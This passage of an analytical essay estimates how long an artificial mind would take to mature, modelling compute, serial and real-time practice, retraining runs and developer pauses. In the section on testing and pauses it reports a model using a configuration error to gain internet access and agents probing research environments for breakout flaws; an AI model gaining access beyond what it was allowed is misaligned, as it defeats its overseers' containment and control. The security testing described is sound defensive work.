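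The other task is earning trust, which can go only as fast as other people do. The communication researcher Jeffrey Hall estimated in 2018 that two people need about 50 hours together to become casual friends and more than 200 to become close ones. A mind that runs at 520 times human speed would wait almost nine subjective minutes for every second the other person paused. It could talk to 520 people at once, but each close friendship would still take more than 200 hours. Most of this delay comes after maturity, though, just as a young doctor is an adult before any patient trusts her. It lengthens the upbringing only if a mind has to go through long relationships itself to understand them.

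Projects with slow results are harder to speed up. Suppose it takes six months to find out whether a business strategy has worked. A mind could try a hundred strategies at once and learn all the results in six months, but ten rounds, each building on the last, would take five years. It could learn many outcomes from case histories as fast as it could read them, but only for choices that other people made.

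Ilya Sutskever explained to Patel why this is a problem for present methods. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a task before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A *value function* shortens the wait by estimating how well the model is doing before the task ends, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game is over. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Patel replied that the developers of DeepSeek's R1 model had found it hard to estimate a value partway through an attempt, because attempts can go in so many directions. Sutskever expects value functions to work eventually.

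A value function would let a mind learn from a six-month project in its first week, provided its estimates were good. Those estimates would have to come from earlier projects that ran to the end or, as Sutskever suggests for people, from evolution. For a truly new kind of project, the first few attempts would have to run to the end.

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems have nearly used up the best human data and will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They want future systems to learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, and from measurable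 results such as a user's heart rate or exam marks instead of a person's opinion of each answer.

Silver and Sutton's programme partly supports and partly weakens P4. AlphaProof's checker gives feedback as fast as a computer can run it, so mathematics and programming may need almost no real-time experience. But an AI that learns from a user's health has to wait for the user's body to change. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials take time, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

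### Keeping what was learned

Experience is useful only if the learner keeps it. *Continual learning* is lasting learning that takes place after a system has entered service, as when a person learns on the job. Neural networks are bad at it because changing their parameters to store something new tends to damage what they already held, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a language model forgets when it is taught new facts. They tested it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before the training. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its score by 89%, and a popular method that trains only a small add-on to the network cut it by 71%. Their own method stores facts in a large memory and changes only the few entries that matter most for the new fact. It cut the score by 11% while teaching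 the model just as much. But an 11% loss each time would still be ruinous for a mind that has to learn thousands of things in succession, because only about a tenth of the original score would be left after 20 such losses.

Yang and colleagues report a less obvious kind of loss from their 2026 experiments with small language models. After further training, some models recovered their performance on familiar examples but could no longer apply the same skill to new ones. A developer who tested only the familiar examples would have missed this loss. The team also trained the model to keep its earlier predictions on ordinary text, which raised the overall score slightly, from 42.02 with ordinary continued training to 42.25.

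Forgetting makes an upbringing longer because a learner that loses part of each skill has to practise it again. This takes little time if the practice is reading, but a great deal if it happens in real time. Developers can also save the parameters and restore an earlier version after a mistake, as the trainers in Chiang's story do when a digient picks up a swear word. The digients then lose three days of experience, including the first time they rolled down a hill.

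### Ten thousand hours

Faster hardware can't shorten practice that has to happen in real time, such as the 20,000 hours with a robot in the earlier example. If a skill takes 10,000 hours of such practice and copies can't share the work, a machine practicing around the clock needs about 14 months.

The figure of 10,000 hours comes from a 1993 study by Anders Ericsson and colleagues, in which the best young violinists at a Berlin academy had practised for about that long by age 20. It was an average for one group, and many skills take much less. The table shows how long some amounts of human practice would take without a break. The surgeon's figure assumes five years of residency at 80 hours a week, the American limit.

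| Practice | Hours | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to drive, by Sutskever's estimate | 10 | 10 hours |
| Private pilot's licence, American minimum | 40 | 1.7 days |
| Becoming a close friend | 200 | 8.3 days |
| *Everything that fits into two weeks* | 336 | 14 days |
| Airline pilot's licence, American minimum | 1,500 | 62.5 days |
| Violinist | 10,000 | 417 days |
| General surgeon | 20,000 | 833 days |

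Byrnes's two weeks therefore allow at most 336 hours of real-time practice, even if everything else happens in parallel. That is more than enough for learning to drive and far too little for surgery. But a surgeon's practice is job training, so it counts against P4 only if "adult" means a fully trained worker. A general education might need very little real-time practice. The hours in the table also depend on the machine being able to practise at any time of day, which isn't possible in surgery when there are no patients.

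A machine may also need a different amount of practice from a person. A mind that learned as inefficiently as today's models might need many times more. But a mind running at 100 times human speed might need less, because it would have 100 subjective hours for each hour of real practice in which to review what happened, imagine alternatives and choose the next exercise. EfficientZero gained a good deal from repeated study of the same play. To fit the violinist's 10,000 hours into two weeks, the extra thinking would have to cut the necessary practice by a factor of 30. Atari systems improved by more than that between 2015 and 2021, but a violin is much harder to imagine accurately than an Atari game.

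## Combining the assumptions into a range

The limits set out earlier for compute time, serial time and experience time give a range for the length of one run:

longest of the three ≤ length of one run ≤ compute time + serial time + experience time

The three parts overlap when the machine can do them at once. A mind that learns from a robot can process the morning's recordings while the robot is still moving, so a run that depends mainly on the robot takes little longer than the practice itself. Their times add when one part has to wait for another to finish. In Byrnes's plan, practice in the real world comes at the very end, so its hours add to everything before it. Compute time and serial time also tend to add. In McCandlish and colleagues' formula, a run takes a minimum number of steps plus more steps, which decrease as the developer adds chips. The sum of the three parts is at most three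 times the largest, so a mistake about overlap can change the result by at most a factor of three, which is much less than the uncertainty in the inputs.

The length of one run is the maturation time. People may wait much longer than that for an adult mind they can use:

wait = full runs in sequence × length of one run + testing and deliberate delay

Only runs that depend on the result of an earlier run count towards the sequence. A developer who starts ten attempts on the same day pays for ten times the hardware but waits for only one run. This is affordable on Byrnes's figures, because forty H100s for two weeks cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour each, so ten simultaneous attempts would cost about $420,000. With Cotra's 1,000-fold penalty, one attempt would cost about $2.1 billion, so most developers would have to try one design at a time.

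### How many full runs

Byrnes's premise P5 is that a developer will need only one or two full-length runs. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he adds that developers may be able to repair a partly trained model instead of starting again.

OpenAI made about 20 such repairs to OpenAI Five during its ten months of training, each time carrying the trained parameters over into the new version. It then trained a network from scratch with the final design. That run took two months, and the new system beat the old one in about 98% of games. OpenAI estimated that starting again after every change would have taken 40 months. The first artificial mind to reach adult level might also be repaired during training, and so take several times as long as the next one.

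Hardware faults often interrupt large runs but cause little delay. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B, about one every three hours, and the cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Disappointing results cause longer delays. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large runs, each lasting months, for the model it then expected to call GPT-5, and that both fell short of its researchers' hopes. Companies rarely publish their failures, so the number of full runs per successful model is probably higher than public reports indicate.

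P5 is less convincing for a new kind of mind than for language models. OpenAI could choose GPT-3's settings from small experiments because larger language models behave much like smaller ones, only better. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would scale the same way. Some faults might also appear only late in an upbringing. If a mind learned normally until the equivalent of age 15 and then turned out to be unable to carry out a plan, experiments that stopped at age five would not have revealed the problem.

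A second training run can take less time than the first. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), a research note on how quickly AI could improve itself, explains that a developer can use a twofold gain in efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, provided the training can run in parallel. For example, suppose the first run takes 257 days of computing, and algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for language models. A second run that started when the first one ended would need only about 119 days. If it included 130 days of steps that had to happen one after another, however, it would take at least 130 days. Better algorithms would not shorten practice that happens in real time.

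### Testing and pauses

Forethought estimated that a leading model's training run took about three months and that frontier releases came one to two years apart. On those figures, training took between an eighth and a quarter of the cycle. Releases have come faster since then, though not every release is trained from scratch. Testing and research can also continue while a model trains, so the rest of the cycle isn't all spent waiting.

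The effect of a deliberate delay depends on when it happens, and a pause during a run lengthens the maturation time itself. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Eleven days add 12% to a 90-day run and 79% to a two-week one. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Nobody can schedule this kind of work precisely, because the time it takes depends on what the tests find.

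Delaying the start of a training run makes the mind arrive later but doesn't make it mature more slowly. In a November 2026 essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

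Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei has recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Byrnes's estimate for the whole upbringing of an artificial mind.

A developer can also hold back a model that has finished training. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months, from February to June 2026. The article points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed run or can check when pre-training starts. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already reported one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the length of these pauses is known mostly from the companies' own accounts.

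Competition probably limits such delays to months. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks a deliberate slowdown would need excellent secrecy and one group far ahead of the others, and would realistically gain months at best. He also expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a brain-like mind once the method is known. In that case, one company's pause would do little to postpone the first adult mind.

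### Three cases

The table applies the model to three sets of inputs. The short case follows Byrnes's premises. The middle case uses Cotra's 1,000-fold penalty and assumes that copies can't share any of the upbringing. The long case is the middle case plus 30,000 hours of real-time practice that copies can't share.

| Input or result | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2 × 10²² FLOP (*Foom & Doom 1*) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Cotra) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Cotra) |
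| Hardware | 40 H100s at 40% of peak speed (assumed) | the cluster that trained Grok 3 (Epoch AI's figures) | the same cluster |
| **Compute time** | 14.5 days | 257 days | 257 days |
| Learning in sequence | 2 subjective years (assumed) at 100 times human speed (Byrnes) | 20 subjective years at 56 times human speed (both assumed) | same as middle |
| **Serial time** | 7 days | 130 days | 130 days |
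| Real-time practice | 100 hours (assumed) | 1,000 hours (assumed) | 30,000 hours (assumed) |
| **Experience time** | 4 days | 42 days | 1,250 days |
| **One run** | 14 to 26 days | 8.5 to 14 months | 3.4 to 4.5 years |
| Full runs in sequence | 1 (Byrnes) | 2 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) |
| Testing and delay | none (assumed) | 5.5 months (Anthropic's two delays) | 5.5 months |
| **Wait for a usable adult mind** | 2 to 4 weeks | 1.9 to 2.8 years | 7.3 to 9.4 years |

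The short case uses 40 chips instead of the ten Byrnes mentions because ten would need 58 days at a realistic speed. The 56-fold speed in the other two cases is the low end of the earlier estimate for a simulated brain spread across 8,192 H100s. It is a placeholder, since nobody knows how much data a real algorithm would have to send between chips. The 5.5 months are the four months Anthropic held back Mythos plus the six-week delay to its next run. A company that had just made an adult-level mind might wait much longer, or might not wait at all because of a rival.

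The time could be longer or shorter than in these cases. If the brain computes at 10²¹ FLOP/s, the earlier calculation gave 700 years on the same cluster, while copying a finished mind takes minutes.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the middle case and changes a single input in each row.

| Change to the middle case | One run | Wait for a usable adult mind |
|---|---|---|
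| None | 8.5 to 14 months | 1.9 to 2.8 years |
| Computation falls to 10²⁴ FLOP (no penalty) | 4.3 to 5.7 months | 1.2 to 1.4 years |
| Computation rises to 10²⁸ FLOP | 7.0 to 7.5 years | 14.5 to 15.5 years |
| The mind runs at 520 times human speed | 8.5 to 10 months | 1.9 to 2.2 years |
| Practice falls to 100 hours | 8.5 to 13 months | 1.9 to 2.6 years |
| Practice rises to 30,000 hours | 3.4 to 4.5 years | 7.3 to 9.4 years |
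| One full run is enough | 8.5 to 14 months | 1.2 to 1.6 years |
| Five full runs are necessary | 8.5 to 14 months | 4.0 to 6.3 years |
| No testing or delay | 8.5 to 14 months | 1.4 to 2.4 years |

Removing the 1,000-fold penalty cuts the computing from 257 days to about six hours, but it shortens the run only by a factor of two to two and a half, because neither more chips nor less computation removes the 130 days of serial steps. Raising the computation tenfold, to the median Cotra reached after allowing for the failure of smaller runs, has a far larger effect, because no other part of the upbringing takes long enough to mask the increase.

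A large computing requirement is easier to deal with than a large practice requirement. A developer facing seven years of computing could wait for better chips or buy ten times as many, if it could afford them and the training could use them. Epoch AI's argument about the longest worthwhile run suggests that few developers would start a seven-year run. Spending more on chips can't shorten 30,000 hours of practice that can't be shared. Real-time practice can therefore do more than any other input to make a long forecast come true.

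The short case is fragile for the same reason. With 1,000 hours of practice instead of 100, a run takes 42 to 63 days. With 30,000 hours, it takes at least 3.4 years. Adding Anthropic's 5.5 months of delay to the short case turns a wait of two to four weeks into one of about six months, almost all of it unrelated to learning. An upbringing can take two weeks only if it needs little computation, few sequential steps and little real-time practice, and a large requirement for any one of these is enough to make it last years.

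### Why the forecasts are uncertain

Nobody has the algorithm assumed in the short case, so most of that case's inputs are guesses about how the algorithm would behave. The real algorithm might also be a mixture. In his comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers could combine a brain-like method with far more imitation of human text than people ever do, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP of it. That would take about 26 days on the hardware that trained Grok 3. Such a mind might reach adult level sooner than one that had to work everything out from scratch, and neither the short nor the middle case covers it.

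The premises are also related, so it is hard to estimate the chance that all of them are true. Suppose, for illustration, that P2 (little computation), P3 (easy to run in parallel) and P4 (fast experience) each have an even chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is one in eight if they are independent, but one in two if they are always true or false together. The premises have at least one common cause, since finding the brain's own algorithm would make low computation more likely and reduce the practice a machine needs.

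But some of the premises may also work against each other. A learner that gets a lot from each hour needs less computation, which helps P2, but its lessons may be harder to divide among copies, which hurts P3. A single weakness can also worsen more than one input. Present systems need far more experience than a person does, which accounts for part of Cotra's penalty and could also lengthen real-time practice. If an artificial mind needed ten times as much real-time practice as the middle case assumes, its 1,000 hours would become 10,000, or 417 days, which is longer than the computing would take. Changing one input at a time therefore understates how far the result could move.

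The dispute over what counts as adult level mostly affects the long case. Its 30,000 hours are more than a general surgeon's residency, so they make most sense if adult level means a finished worker in a demanding job. If it means being able to learn such a job, the same hours would equal about five years of a child's waking life, and Byrnes considers a requirement that large highly unlikely. Even with an agreed definition, it may be hard to say exactly when a mind that keeps learning reaches adult level. Byrnes notes that such a system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

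No artificial mind has grown from an untrained state to general adult level, so forecasters must rely on partial comparisons with children, game-playing programs and language models. Each comparison suggests a different duration, and the estimate depends largely on which one a forecaster chooses. Byrnes's estimate fell tenfold between 2021 and 2025, although nobody trained a brain-like mind in that time.

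### What surveys have asked

Expert surveys offer little help because they have focused on when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then spread or improve. The closest is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. Its listed topics do not include how long one such mind takes to form.

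The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 20% probability that somebody will create a digital mind by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long digital minds would take to match the combined capacity for welfare of various numbers of humans.

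| Combined welfare capacity | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out answers of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

A few respondents who expected growth to take centuries or longer raised the means far above the medians. Averages of maturation-time forecasts would probably have the same problem, since one forecast of twenty years outweighs hundreds of two weeks. The survey's medians have weaknesses too, as Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Some respondents argued that a first mind by 2040 implies that such minds are fairly easy to make, which favours fast growth afterwards.

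These answers give longer reproduction times than a simple calculation would suggest. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain, the cluster that trained Grok 3 could run about 45,000 minds at human speed as soon as it had finished training one, if memory allowed. Some respondents also noted that the chips used for training could switch to running copies. Others expected weak demand, government limits or developers' caution to slow growth in the number of copies. Growth would also be slower if a mind needed far more computation than a brain.

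In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) also estimates how many digital minds there could be, rather than how long one takes to form. He uses a looser definition, based on visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn and grow, and finds that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He expects demand to limit the numbers more than computing power will. Such an estimate can treat each mind as already formed, because a developer who has trained one model can serve millions of users with copies of it.
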